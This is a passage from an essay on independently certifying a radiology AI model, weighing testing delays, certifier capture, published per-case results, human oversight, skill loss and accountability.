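A certifier can compare error rates without relying on the developer's staff, because the comparison takes radiologists and statisticians, who also work elsewhere. Developers do know their models best, and an outsider may ask the wrong questions. Frontier Model Forum (2025) accordingly treats outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise "where appropriate". The developer's engineers are more necessary for working out why the model fails and whether a rare kind of X-ray might cause errors. A certifier can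 question them without letting them choose the images or decide the result.

A stronger objection is that if the machine really is safer, delaying its use for testing will lead to deaths. Suppose the hospitals in a region take a million X-rays a year. A model that cut the misreading rate from 2 percent to 1.6 percent would prevent 4,000 mistakes a year, so delaying it for a six-month test would mean 2,000 more mistakes. But if the model actually misreads 2.4 percent and nobody finds out for three years, approving it without a test would cause 12,000 extra mistakes. If those are the only two possibilities and the test is always right, skipping it makes sense only for someone already more than 86 percent sure that the model is better.

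That threshold falls if hospitals can detect a bad model quickly. The model could start by giving radiologists a second opinion, so patients would get some of the benefit during the test. A certifier should therefore work quickly and have a deadline, but delay alone doesn't justify relying on the maker's figures.

Public certifiers can be captured too. For a new body to audit the auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding and a board that more than one government helps appoint, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. This would help, though large companies can lobby several governments at once. Publishing the result for each test case is probably better protection because it works even if the certifier is biased. For each X-ray, the certifier could publish whether the model was right and whether the radiologist was, without releasing the image,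 so the test would stay secret. Anyone could then recalculate the error rates.

### What no certifier can settle

Even if a fully independent certifier confirms the 1.6 percent, the hospital still has to decide whether fewer mistakes justify giving up radiologists who could intervene. Radiologists rarely all make the same mistake at once, but one faulty update could affect every hospital that uses the model. A certifier can test for failures that somebody has thought of, while people who want to keep human control value it mostly as protection against failures nobody has anticipated.

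Supporters of letting the model work alone can reply that human control is only as useful as the human's interventions. A radiologist who has approved a thousand correct readings in a row may miss the next wrong one or overrule a right one. A certifier can measure how often radiologists make these errors in ordinary work. If overruling the model causes more mistakes than it prevents, keeping the radiologist in charge harms patients to guard against an emergency that may never happen.

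Lost skill is harder to recover than a withdrawn approval. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave the gradual loss of human skills outside the scope of their audits, although they don't oppose auditing it. Hospitals that stopped training radiologists could not quickly go back to them if the model failed. But people have given up many skills to machines without regretting it, and training doctors for work they no longer do takes time from patients.

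People disagree in a similar way about accountability. A patient can ask a radiologist to explain a mistake, and a medical board can take away the radiologist's licence. The law could make the company compensate patients without proof of negligence, which might be more useful to them than an explanation. Some people would still think it wrong for no individual to answer for a medical decision, and more accurate measurements of the error rate would not show that they were mistaken.

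One compromise is to have radiologists keep reading 5 percent of the X-rays by themselves. This would preserve some of their skill and provide a current human error rate to test the next model against. With a million X-rays a year, it would also lead to about 200 more mistakes annually than letting the model read everything. Someone who answers to patients or voters should decide whether the benefits justify those mistakes.
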